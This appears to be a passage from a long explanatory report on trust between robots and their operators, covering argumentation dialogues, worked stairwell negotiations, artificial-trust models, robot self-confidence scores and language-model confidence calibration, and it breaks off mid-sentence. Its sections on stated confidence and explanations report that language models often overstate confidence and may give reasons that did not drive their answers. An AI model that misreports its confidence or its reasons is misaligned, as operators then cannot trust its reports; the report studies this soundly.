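The surroundings may change during a long conversation, so the robot checks its sensors again afterwards and replans if necessary. In the stairs example, this would stop it from acting on an agreement about dry steps if water had since started coming in.

Azhar and Sklar implemented only information-seeking, inquiry and persuasion dialogues. Their experiment therefore tests how people respond to a robot that gives reasons and seeks agreement, but not how they respond to one that bargains over the terms of its work.

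### An obedient robot and one that argues

Sixty people, nearly all of them undergraduates, played a treasure hunt with two robots. In each game, the robot searched an arena that the player could not enter, and it used energy whenever it moved, took a picture or sent one. The team gained points for identifying treasures correctly and lost points for mistakes. Twenty-seven people played with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones.

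Robot Mary obeyed orders, so the player chose which rooms to visit and in what order, then judged the pictures alone. Robot Fiona made its own plan, compared it with the player's, and started a dialogue if they differed. It also discussed what the pictures showed. Everyone played with both robots, and half of them started with Fiona.

Azhar and Sklar give one of the dialogues in full. The player wanted to visit rooms 3, 4, 6 and 5, in that order, but the robot, Fiona, proposed 4, 5, 6 and 3. The player could click to agree, disagree or ask why, and asked why. Fiona replied that it had calculated a lower cost for its own route, and the player agreed. The reply didn't include the cost of either route, so the player accepted Fiona's claim on trust.

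The article reports F values, which compare the variation between the two robots with the unexplained variation. An F value above about 6.9 is significant at the 1% level. The article doesn't give effect sizes, but readers can use the F values to roughly estimate partial eta squared, the share of variation due to the choice of robot after excluding what the other factors explain.

| Measure | Result with Fiona, compared with Mary | F | Partial eta squared (calculated) |
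| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent planning | Longer | 55.33 | 0.32 |
| Time spent carrying out the plan | Shorter | 24.25 | 0.17 |
| Distance travelled | Shorter | 27.32 | 0.19 |
| Game score | Higher | 15.02 | 0.11 |
| Trust | Higher | 52.50 | 0.13 |
| Ease of collaboration | Higher | 18.47 | 0.05 |
| Understanding of the task | Higher | 21.36 | 0.16 |

There was no significant difference in how successful players thought the games were, how much effort communication took or how mentally demanding they found the task, although the researchers had expected the dialogue to feel like more work.

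The effect sizes are approximate because the analysis treated two games by the same person as if different people had played them. For trust, it also appears, from the published figures, to have counted each person's three answers about each robot as separate observations.

A bigger problem is that Fiona had a route planner that Mary's players could not consult, so they had to judge distances from the map by eye. This could explain the shorter routes and faster games even if the dialogue contributed nothing. To separate the planner's effect from the dialogue's, the study would have needed a third robot that displayed the best route and then followed orders.

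The trust result has a similar weakness. One trust item asked whether "a robot" can be a trustworthy collaborator, which is about robots in general rather than Fiona. Players may have been right to trust Fiona more, since its routes were efficient. But the article describes no games in which Fiona's advice was bad, so we can't tell whether players would have trusted it less when they should have.

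### Bargaining at the top of the stairs

In the stairwell example, suppose the operator puts the robot's chance of success at 0.8 because eight of its last ten descents succeeded. The robot puts it at 0.5, though how a robot could arrive at such a figure is a separate problem. As before, success is worth 10, failure −15 and remote control 2.

The table shows one possible exchange, using the moves in Sklar and colleagues' protocols. In it, a dialogue about beliefs takes place inside a negotiation about the task. The commitments are what each party has put on record by the end of each turn.

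| Turn | Move | Operator's estimate | Robot's estimate | Operator's commitments | Robot's commitments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The operator requests an unsupervised descent | 0.8 | 0.5 | Wants an unsupervised descent | None |
| 2 | The robot challenges the request | 0.8 | 0.5 | Wants an unsupervised descent | None |
| 3 | The operator gives the record of eight successes in ten | 0.8 | 0.5 | Wants an unsupervised descent; the chance is 0.8, from the record | None |
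| 4 | The robot asserts that today's chance is 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | As in turn 3 | The chance is 0.5 |
| 5 | The operator challenges the figure | 0.8 | 0.5 | As in turn 3 | The chance is 0.5 |
| 6 | The robot reports a worn knee and a cracked third step, with test results for such conditions | 0.8 | 0.5 | As in turn 3 | The chance is 0.5, because of the knee and the step |
| 7 | The operator accepts the robot's figure | 0.5 | 0.5 | Wants an unsupervised descent; the chance is 0.5 | As in turn 6 |
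| 8 | The robot promises to halt at each landing if the operator will check its pictures there | 0.5 | 0.5 | As in turn 7 | As in turn 6; will halt if the operator checks |
| 9 | The operator accepts | 0.5 | 0.5 | The chance is 0.5; will check the picture at each landing | The chance is 0.5; will halt at each landing until cleared |

The robot's challenge in turn 2 reveals the operator's estimate. Until then, the robot could not know that they disagreed. Its evidence in turn 6 undermines the operator's argument, which assumed that the stairs and the knee were in the same condition as last month. The operator may change their mind at that point, but the robot learns of it only in turn 7, and the record would look the same if the operator had clicked "accept" just to end the conversation.

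With both estimates at 0.5, unsupervised descent is a bad choice:

10 × 0.5 − 15 × 0.5 = −2.5, compared with 2 for remote control

The operator would therefore drive, but the promise in turn 8 changes the terms, much as the earlier agreement to halt when a step shifts did. A robot that halts at each landing can still fail, but the operator can intervene before it does much damage, and they put the cost of such a failure at 3 instead of 15. The restricted descent is better than remote control if

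10p − 3(1 − p) > 2, so 13p > 5, so p > 0.38 (approximately).

At 0.5 it is worth 10 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Correcting the operator's estimate raised the average result by 4.5 units, from −2.5 to 2, and changing the terms added another 1.5.

The operator and the robot could have agreed on the terms without agreeing on the estimate. If the operator had kept to 0.8, they would have valued the unsupervised descent at 5 and the restricted one at 7.4. Halting at the landings is better on either estimate, so the robot didn't need to change the operator's estimate to get a safer arrangement. Agreeing only on the terms is useful when the evidence is weak or the operator is in a hurry.

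The calculation leaves out the operator's time. Subtracting 0.3 units for each of four landings, 1.2 in total, would leave the restricted descent worth 2.3, slightly more than remote control. With six landings, it would be worth only 1.7, and remote control would be the better choice.

It also assumes that the operator checks the pictures as agreed. Suppose they check properly with probability r and otherwise approve the descent without looking, in which case a failure loses 15 as before. The restricted descent is then worth 6r − 2.5 on average, which is more than 2 only if r is above 0.75. If the operator checks only half the time, these terms are worse than remote control.

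### How far can the robot rely on the operator?

Artificial trust is the system's estimate of how far it can rely on the human for a task. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether the person can do the task (competence) and whether they will (willingness). They suggest that a machine could use these estimates to divide up the work, for example by taking on the tasks its human partner least wants to do. They warn that there is no true value to check the estimates against, and recommend judging a model by whether it improves the team's performance and the human's trust and satisfaction.

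That may be necessary for something as broad as willingness, but it could reward a model that makes people happy while misjudging them. Narrow duties are easier to check. The robot can log how quickly the operator answers its calls, and an engineer can occasionally insert a picture with a known hazard to see whether the operator notices it.

Petousakis, Cangelosi and colleagues (2024), in *The ATTUNE model for Artificial Trust Towards Human Operators*, built an estimate from what a robot can observe while a person drives it by remote control. It combines three scores, each between 0 and 1:

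- Attention, based on the angle of the operator's head. The score is close to 1 when they face the screen, 0.5 at 17 degrees and close to 0 a few degrees beyond that.
- Intent, based on another program's estimate of where the operator is trying to go.
- Performance, based on how far the robot's path departs from the ideal one.

While the operator is facing the screen, these scores have weights of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.15. When the head angle exceeds 17 degrees, the weights for attention and intent change to 0.5 and 0.35, which penalises driving without looking. Take an operator with scores of 1 for attention, 0.93 for intent and 0.90 for performance:

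0.3 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.95

If they turn away from the screen and nothing else changes, the estimate drops to 0.46. The model then adjusts the total for important events. A collision subtracts 0.2 and a successful inspection adds 0.033, so about six successful inspections offset one collision.

Petousakis and colleagues tested the model by replaying recordings of people who had driven a simulated robot around a disaster site. They ranked the drivers by the model's estimates, then compared this ranking with the drivers' results and the researchers' own judgement of the driving. The rankings mostly agreed, with exceptions including a driver who had collisions but ranked in the middle, and one who inspected everything without a collision but ranked lower than expected.

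This is weak evidence that the model can identify reliable operators. Its estimate includes collisions and completed inspections, which the researchers also used to judge the drivers, so some agreement was inevitable. The researchers chose the weights by expert judgement, partly because those weights gave an even spread of results. The robot never acted on its estimates, so the test doesn't show whether they would have made the work safer.

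An ATTUNE score also can't serve as the probability in the stairwell negotiation, because a score of 0.75 does not mean that the operator will do their part three times in four. The score measures how someone drives, whereas the robot on the landing needs to predict whether the operator will look at a picture and notice the crack. An excellent driver may be careless about checking pictures, so artificial trust has to be as specific to the task as the operator's trust in the robot.

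### Telling people how far the machine trusts them

Once a system has such an estimate, it can tell the operator, who might then correct the estimate, do better or take offence. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this with 120 people, most of them young and with a background in computer science (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?*, 2025). Each participant spent up to ten minutes rescuing victims in a simple computer game with an artificial partner called RescueBot.

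RescueBot rated the participant's competence and willingness for three tasks: searching rooms, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. The ratings started at zero and changed with what the participant did. If the participant falsely reported a critically injured victim, both ratings fell by 0.4. If the participant told RescueBot where they were going to search, its trust in them rose.

One group received only ordinary messages about the rescue. The other five also learned RescueBot's ratings, through one of these methods:

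- short text messages that explained each change as it happened
- a bar chart that changed during play, without explanations
- charts that changed during play, with explanations
- text summaries at intervals, with explanations
- charts at intervals, with explanations

Participants then rated their trust in RescueBot and their satisfaction on five-point scales. Average trust was 3.66 in the group with only ordinary messages and between 4.09 and 4.24 in the four groups that received explanations. Average satisfaction was 3.79 in the ordinary-message group and between 4.28 and 4.51 in the explanation groups. All these differences were statistically significant. The group that saw only the bar chart did not differ significantly from the ordinary-message group on either measure.

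Explanations may therefore matter more than the figures, although the experiment cannot establish this. A different student designed each method, so the methods differed in several ways at once, and none of the five did significantly better than any other.

It is also hard to say whether the higher trust was more accurate, because RescueBot had the same abilities in every group and the experiment did not measure how much trust those abilities deserved. Participants' compliance, the proportion of RescueBot's suggested tasks that they took on, did not change significantly.

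RescueBot's final rating of the participants' competence rose from 0.66 with ordinary messages to between 0.80 and 0.82 in three groups, including the one that saw only the bar chart. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest that people may have used the ratings to guide their behavior. That would be welcome if the ratings reward good teamwork, but people can also learn to raise their ratings without working better with the robot. An operator who learns that the stairwell robot measures reply speed may start to clear each landing without looking at the picture.

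RescueBot's ratings were high in every group, so most of what participants heard was favourable. The experiment shows that people respond well when a machine explains why it trusts them, but gives little evidence of how they respond when it says it doesn't. That response matters most in the stairwell, because the robot has to withdraw its offer to an operator who has missed half its calls. The robot would probably do better to cite the missed calls than to announce low trust, since the operator can check the log and explain what happened.

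### Questions that people ignore

A negotiation also fails if one party doesn't realise they can reply. Lakhnati, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Exploring a GPT-based Large Language Model for Variable Autonomy*, observed this with 12 people who gave spoken instructions to three simulated robots in virtual reality. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 controlled each robot and wrote its replies. Participants had seven tasks, such as fetching a key from behind a glass pane, and could say whatever they liked.

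The robots often asked questions. Some participants answered them, while others used the information in them to give a new command that made sense on its own. For example, one robot said it could put a vase only on certain surfaces and asked which one to use. One participant answered "on the ground". Another repeated the whole instruction, starting with the robot's name and adding that the vase should go on the ground.

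In interviews, participants said a significant reason they didn't answer was that they doubted the robot would understand. One recognised that the robots were offering a dialogue but didn't believe they would understand a reply. The delay between question and answer made this participant suspect that the robot's memory had been wiped. Another had initially planned to name the robot and give a full command every time, and the risk of a serious mistake if an instruction reached the wrong robot reinforced this plan. Several compared the experience to talking to a young child, and one to talking to a dog.

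These participants did use what the robots told them. The participant with the vase, for example, supplied the missing detail. But a new command is an unclear answer to a conditional offer. If the stairwell robot offers to halt at each landing in return for picture checks, and the operator replies "go down to the first landing", the robot cannot tell whether the operator has accepted the offer or just given the next order.

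The robots made things worse by sometimes asking for permission to approach an object that a participant had just told them to pick up. This seemed pointless to people who expected the robot to walk over and get it. Software agents that ask permission for every small step have a similar problem. Participants also found the replies slow and too long. Those who began with simple commands generally kept to them, so a bad first impression may determine how much negotiation takes place.

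In at least one case, a participant and a robot argued after the robot said it could not reach a key behind the glass pane. The participant got another robot to open the way, but the first still refused and repeated its earlier reason. It went only after the participant told it the glass was open. Lakhnati and colleagues note that the model repeated mistakes even after receiving correct information about its surroundings, because its earlier statements were part of its later input. In Sklar and colleagues' design, by contrast, the robot keeps what it has said separate from what it believes and checks its sensors again before acting.

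The study had too few participants to show how common any of this is. Later language models may be faster and less rigid, but people who expect a machine not to understand them will find this out only if they try answering it.

Azhar and Sklar's robot avoided the problem by offering a few replies to click on, all of which it could handle. This removes the doubt but prevents the operator from proposing terms the designer didn't foresee. With either kind of interface, a work agreement should state what happens when the operator doesn't answer. In the stairwell, the robot stays on the landing rather than treating silence as permission, although waiting uses time and battery power.

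## What can the machine truthfully say about its own competence?

In the negotiation at the top of the stairs, the robot put its chance of success at 0.5, and the agreement that followed depended on that figure. A self-assessment is a system's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2017) uses the term "algorithmic assurances" for parts of a system that designers program specifically to calibrate users' trust. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a machine could provide such an assurance through machine self-confidence, its assessment of its own capabilities.

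A robot can assess its own competence by simulating its plan many times, looking up how it did at similar tasks, and comparing its model's predictions with its sensor readings.

### Five things to check

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents the most detailed method. It mainly covers machines that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. A program called a solver searches the model for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state. Large models have too many states to search fully, so the solver usually only approximates the best policy.

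Their method divides self-confidence into five factors:

| Factor | Question | Example from the stairwell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment with user intent | Does the model reward what the operator wants? | Does it treat a broken robot as worse than a slow inspection? |
| Model and data validity | Do the model's predictions match what happens? | Does the robot slip as rarely as the model predicts? |
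| Solver quality | Is the plan close to the best one available? | Did the solver have time to find the safer route by the wall? |
| Expected outcome | Is the plan likely to give a good enough result? | How often do simulated descents succeed? |
| Past experience | What do records of similar tasks suggest? | How did the robot do on other damaged stairs? |

The 2024 paper gives full calculations for only two factors, solver quality and expected outcome. The others are harder because they concern the model itself, which contains its designers' judgements about what matters. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for establishing whether a model covers everything the user cares about.

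### From simulations to a score

Their running example is a truck that has to deliver doughnuts without being caught by a motorcycle gang. Before the truck leaves, a program simulates the trip many times and records the total reward from each run. The supervisor sets a standard, which is the lowest acceptable result. The program then calculates two averages over all the runs:

- the upper partial moment (UPM), which is the average amount above the standard, counting worse results as zero
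- the lower partial moment (LPM), which is the average amount below the standard, counting better results as zero

In its simplest form, the self-confidence score is

(UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM),

which runs from −1 to 1.

In the stairwell, a sensible standard is 2, the value of driving by remote control. A successful descent is worth 10, which is 8 above the standard, and a failure is worth −15, which is 17 below it. If half the simulated descents succeed:

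UPM = 0.5 × 8 = 4

LPM = 0.5 × 17 = 8.5

score = (4 − 8.5) / (4 + 8.5) = −0.36

At a success rate of 0.68, both moments are 5.44 and the score is zero. The threshold is the same as before because UPM − LPM always equals the average result minus the standard, so the score is positive exactly when delegation is better than remote control on average.

However, the score omits information an operator may need. Israelsen and colleagues note that a moderately positive score could mean a likely small gain with a remote chance of a large loss, or an unlikely large gain with likely small losses. If every gain and loss were a hundred times larger, the score would stay the same. The robot should therefore be able to report separately how likely it is to succeed and how much would be lost if it failed.

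A low score doesn't show its cause either. In one simulation, the truck scored −1 on a fairly easy map because its solver had stopped before finding a good policy. The score was accurate about the result, but a supervisor who saw nothing else might have blamed the roads. The solver quality factor addresses this by comparing the solver's results with those of a solver the designers trust. A solver that does well on a small map may do badly on a larger one. On a map with 13 junctions, solvers that searched between 6 and 10 steps ahead did about equally well, but on a map with 45, solvers that searched 7 or 10 steps ahead did much worse than one that searched 25.

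### What 20 simulated descents can show

Suppose the robot simulates the descent 20 times and succeeds in 10. Its estimate is 0.5, but another 20 runs could easily give 8 successes or 13. A 95% Wilson interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the small number of runs. If p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96, the interval has

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

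half-width = z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Here the centre is 0.50 and the half-width is 0.20, so the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.70. It still includes 0.68, so the simulations don't rule out that delegation is the better choice. An operator who must decide immediately should still go by the estimate of 0.5 and drive. If there is time, the robot can run more simulations:

| Simulated descents | Successes | 95% interval |
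| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Suppose the simulator assumes dry steps, but one of them is wet and the real chance of success is 0.4. Only the first interval includes 0.4, because the extra simulations narrowed the interval around the chance of success on dry steps.

The error in the estimate has two parts:

estimate − real chance = (estimate − simulator's long-run rate) + (simulator's long-run rate − real chance)

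The first part tends to shrink as the robot does more runs, typically to a tenth with 100 times as many. The second part stays at 0.1 in this example regardless of the number of runs. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the data behind their scores come largely from "the agent's own rendition of the task".

Real descents can expose the error, but slowly, and each failure could mean losing a robot. If the true chance of success were 0.5, two or fewer successes in ten descents would still happen about 5% of the time.

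### Noticing that the model is wrong

A robot can also check its model while it works. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) does this with an existing measure, the surprise index, and derives a formula for models whose predictions follow a normal distribution. The index is the total probability, under the model, of all observations less likely than the robot's latest one. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower values mean the observation was more surprising.

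For example, the stairwell robot's model might predict that step times are normally distributed with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second. If a step takes 4.5 seconds, the index is about 0.62. If it takes 6 seconds, the index is about 0.05, which is a reason to doubt the model.

In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested the index on a simulated wheeled robot, with 20 trials per condition. The index averaged 0.88 when the model was accurate, 0.16 when the model was missing a rough patch of ground, and 0.08 when it was missing a wall that blocked the route.

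These averages clearly separate the good model from the bad ones, but 0.88 is oddly high. If a model predicts the right amount of variation, the index for a single measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The higher average suggests this model predicted more variation than the robot encountered. The model could therefore miss small changes, although it caught these large ones.

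The check took about 0.003 seconds per observation, while a new set of ten detailed simulations took about 46 seconds. Conlon and colleagues therefore had the robot repeat its self-assessment only when the index fell below a threshold. A higher threshold kept its confidence more accurate but used more computing time. When the robot's sensors detected the wall, it added the wall to its model, and its confidence in reaching the goal fell almost to zero.

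On the stairs, a slow or slippery first step could prompt the robot to stop and tell the operator that its earlier figure no longer applies. But the check can detect only problems that affect something the designers chose to monitor, and only after the robot has encountered them, so it gives no warning if the first problem is a fall.

### Comparing the task with past ones

Past results avoid the simulator's errors because they come from real attempts, but it is hard to decide which past tasks are similar enough to the new one. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, a study of robots that use one large model for many household tasks. They tried measuring similarity with a language model and by comparing the wording of task descriptions, but three lab members judging the tasks independently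 were more consistent.

Even a carefully matched task can be a misleading guide to how well a robot will perform. In one example from the study, the robot succeeded in one of five attempts to move a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door, although it had succeeded in four of five at the most similar task. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference, but an operator who saw only the similar task would have expected the robot to do well.

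The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 from the analysis. Participants saw different combinations of the robot's success rate and a likely failure, for the requested task and a similar one. Each piece of information made them more likely to say they could assess the robot, and success rates had the larger effect. They also valued descriptions of failures, and wanted both past results and the robot's own estimates. However, the "estimates" in this study were real test results presented as estimates. The study therefore shows how people respond to accurate self-assessments, but not whether a robot can produce them.

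### Do operators use these reports?

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people to guide a simulated robot past craters. Participants could let the robot drive itself, take over or abort the mission. Before some tasks, they saw a one-sentence report of the robot's confidence in reaching the goal, such as "good confidence". In the version with calculated reports, the wording depended on 100 simulations of the task.

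Teams failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, although they also aborted more missions. Participants' ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly. The reports reduced failures without much increase in trust, which is encouraging because a truthful report will often discourage the operator. The main analysis left out another group that received random reports, so it can't establish that the accuracy of the reports caused the drop in failures.

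### A robot that explains its assessment

A confidence level helps the operator decide whether to follow the robot, but doesn't explain why the robot is that confident. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) compared giving a confidence level with describing what the robot had sensed. Their simulated robot used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for planning when the machine cannot directly observe the state of the world. The robot combined readings from imperfect sensors into probabilities, such as a 33% chance that a building contained toxic chemicals. It then weighed the possible consequences of each recommendation and chose the recommendation with the highest expected reward.

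The researchers wrote sentence templates that a program filled in with values from this model. The templates could report the robot's recommendation, its confidence, the likely consequences, its sensor readings, how often it expected a sensor to fail, or its goal. The explanations matched the robot's decision process because they used the same values as the decision.

Each participant carried out three missions, searching eight buildings in each. The robot scanned a building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant decided whether to put on protective gear before entering. Putting on the gear took time, but if the participant entered a dangerous building without it, their character died and the team had to search the whole town again.

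The experiment tested six versions of the robot, and each participant worked with only one. The robot was either always right or had a faulty camera that sometimes failed to detect gunmen. It gave its recommendation alone, with a confidence level such as 78%, or with a description of what its chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected. Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 140.

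| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty camera | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Faulty camera | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% | 77.4% |
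| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.7% |

With the faulty robot, both types of explanation significantly increased trust, correct decisions and successful missions, but did not significantly change how often people followed the robot's recommendations. People appear to have become better at choosing which recommendations to follow. The robot's errors affected about 17% of decisions, so always following it would have led to the right decision about 83% of the time. Both groups that received explanations beat this rate, and the group without explanations fell below it.

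The explanations could help because they changed when the robot was wrong. If the camera missed a gunman but the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation, the conflicting evidence lowered the robot's confidence. A participant could learn to put on the gear whenever the confidence figure was low or the microphone and camera disagreed. This would not have worked if all the sensors had missed the danger, because the robot would have reported high confidence in a wrong answer. The experiment did not test that case.

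When the robot was always right, participants had no errors to detect, and neither explanation had a significant effect on any measure. Participants who saw confidence levels made fewer correct decisions than those who saw no explanation. That difference may be due to chance, but a truthful statement of doubt can make people reject good advice.

An explanation can also raise trust without helping people judge a particular recommendation. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants received an explanation of the machine's errors before they began. Wang and colleagues, who contrast their own results with that experiment, suggest that the explanation served more or less as an excuse, because it could not show people which later recommendations to doubt.

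It is harder to tell whether trust in the faulty robot was accurate. When it gave explanations, people rated its ability almost as highly as that of the robot that was always right, although the explanations did not improve its camera. Wang and colleagues suggest that the robot had become more useful, which is plausible because decisions improved. But the ratings alone can't distinguish this from overtrust.

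There were no significant differences between the two types of explanation, but they are useful for different purposes. The sensor readings could help someone identify the broken camera, while a confidence level could not. Participants who saw only confidence levels still felt they understood how the robot made decisions. The researchers call this "concerning" and note that they measured understanding only by asking participants about it.

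### Can a language model state its confidence?

When someone asks a language model how sure it is, it normally generates a number as more text, after its reasoning and answer, rather than filling in a template from a known calculation. This number is trustworthy only if it reliably tracks the chance that the answer is right.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, published in 2026, distinguishes calibration from discrimination. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if it gives higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is calibrated but does not discriminate.

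The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It is zero for a model that always states 50% confidence and is right half the time. The Brier score is more informative because it can distinguish between models with the same calibration error. It averages the squared difference between each stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model that always states 50% scores 0.25. A model that states 90% for half its answers and 10% for the rest, and is right at those rates, also has zero calibration error but scores 0.09.

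Recent studies mostly find that models state too much confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports average gaps of 16 to 27 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy for four models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports stated confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, but its models answered only 16% to 29% of the ten-choice questions correctly, so they are a poor guide to stronger ones. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

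The problem may lie partly in how models report what they have computed. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether their answers are right, but this information is almost unrelated to the signal that controls their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this information improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence to a small set of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Changing ten of them greatly improved calibration.

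Both corrections require access to the model's internals. An operator who sees only the model's answers can instead recalibrate its stated confidence. If a model has been right 65% of the time when it stated 90%, the operator reads its next "90%" as 65%. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, recalibration reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. But it doesn't help the operator separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives them all the same confidence.

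The correction also has to suit the task. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* finds that overconfidence varies between tasks, so a correction learned from exam questions may not apply to a damaged staircase. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations in which the prompt had large effects and no way of asking for confidence was best in every case. It adds that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. A work agreement could address this by requiring the system to ask whenever its recalibrated confidence is below the operator's threshold.

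### Does its explanation match how it reached the answer?

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the robot's sensor report described readings used in its decision. When a language model explains a recommendation, it generates a plausible reason that may not have affected the answer. It might cite the worn knee as its reason for advising against a descent when the operator's nervous wording had more influence.

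An engineer can test whether a model's explanation gives the real reasons for its advice by changing one input at a time. If the explanation cites a damaged knee but the advice stays the same when the input describes a sound one, the knee was probably not the deciding reason. If the advice changes when the operator sounds more cheerful and the explanation still mentions only the knee, the explanation has left out the effect of the operator's tone.

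The confidence studies do not apply this test to explanations, so they can't show how often models' reasons are accurate. They do show that a model's report about itself can differ from the information inside it, which is grounds for caution. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* also describes a 2025 study that attributes overconfidence partly to models failing to account for their own answer when they state their confidence.

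A robot controlled by a language model can judge its competence using more than the model's opinion of itself. *iAm.md* (2026) describes a system in which the model has a document about the robot's body and writes checks that a computer can run, such as whether an object is within reach. When an attempt fails, the model revises the checks and keeps them for later tasks. With the document, the system completed its first task in about 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp an object succeeded. Without it, the system did not finish within its 110-minute limit, and all 19 grasp attempts failed.

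This appears to be a single comparison, so it is weak evidence that the document caused the improvement. A second task took longer than the first, about 95 minutes, even though it reused the earlier work. But an operator can rerun a reach check or compare its result with the robot's next attempt, which they cannot do with a bare statement that the robot is 90% sure.

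## How can the machine tell that trust is misplaced, and what should it say?

The robot at the top of the damaged stairwell estimates its chance of success at 0.5, but it also needs to know what the operator expects before it can decide whether to speak. A warning wastes the operator's time if they already expect 0.5, but if they expect 0.8, they are about to make a bad decision. In the negotiation, the robot learned what the operator expected by challenging them to justify the request. Few operators would tolerate that before every task, so researchers have tried to infer trust from what operators do.

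### Signs of trust in behaviour

People who trust a robot tend to leave it alone. As Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) explain in *Trust-Aware Planning*, a supervisor accepts vulnerability to a robot by not watching it, or by seeing it do something unexpected and letting it continue. They therefore expect monitoring and intervention to become rarer as trust rises. The same may be true of requests for a status report. But behaviour shows reliance, and each of these signs can have a cause other than trust:

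| What the operator does | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes over the controls | Low trust | They saw a hazard that the robot's sensors missed |
| Checks every picture | Low trust | The work agreement requires it |
| Asks for a status report | Low trust | Their manager wants an update |
| Delegates without checking | High trust | They have no time to do anything else |

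Perkins and colleagues note that frustration can also look like distrust, and suggest that a robot should sometimes "respect" the operator's apparent trust instead of trying to change it. For example, if the robot has performed well and already tried to raise the operator's trust, but the operator still rejects its work, something other than the robot may be bothering them. More messages would only add to their workload.

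### A model that counts successes and failures

A simple way to estimate trust is to assume that it follows the robot's record. The model describes the operator's trust with a Beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a proportion and has two parameters, α and β. Its average is α / (α + β). Each success the operator sees adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β.

Suppose the operator starts at Beta(2, 2), as if they had already seen two successes and two failures. They then watch ten descents, of which eight succeed:

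α = 2 + 8 = 10

β = 2 + 2 = 4

expected success rate = 10/14, or about 0.71

In the negotiation, the operator quoted the record of eight in ten. The starting values lower this estimate, but it is still above the threshold of 0.68, so the model predicts that the operator will send the robot. The robot's own estimate for this stairwell is 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the robot should speak.

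The spread of the distribution can also help the robot decide whether to interrupt. If the spread represents the robot's uncertainty about the operator, the probability that the operator's trust is above 0.68 is about 0.64. Sending the robot when its true chance of success is 0.5 loses 4.5 units compared with remote control, so the average loss from staying silent is 0.64 × 4.5, or about 2.9 units. If the operator would believe the warning, the robot should give it unless the interruption would lose more than that.

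People differ in how they weigh successes and failures. Perkins and colleagues describe a version of the model by Guo and Yang that gives each person their own starting values and their own weights for successes and failures. Guo and Yang tested it on existing data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones, and its predictions of trust had a typical error of 0.072.

On the stairs, the prediction depends on how heavily the operator weighs failures. If this operator counts each failure twice, β becomes 6 and the expected rate falls to 10/16, or about 0.63, so they would choose remote control even without a warning. The prediction changes if a failure counts for more than about 1.35 successes, and a robot with a new operator can't reliably predict which side of that threshold they are on.

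The operator's behaviour can then correct the estimate. Suppose that operators who would delegate ask for a status report on 20% of descents, and those who wouldn't ask on 60%. If this operator asks for one, the probability that they would delegate falls from 0.64 to

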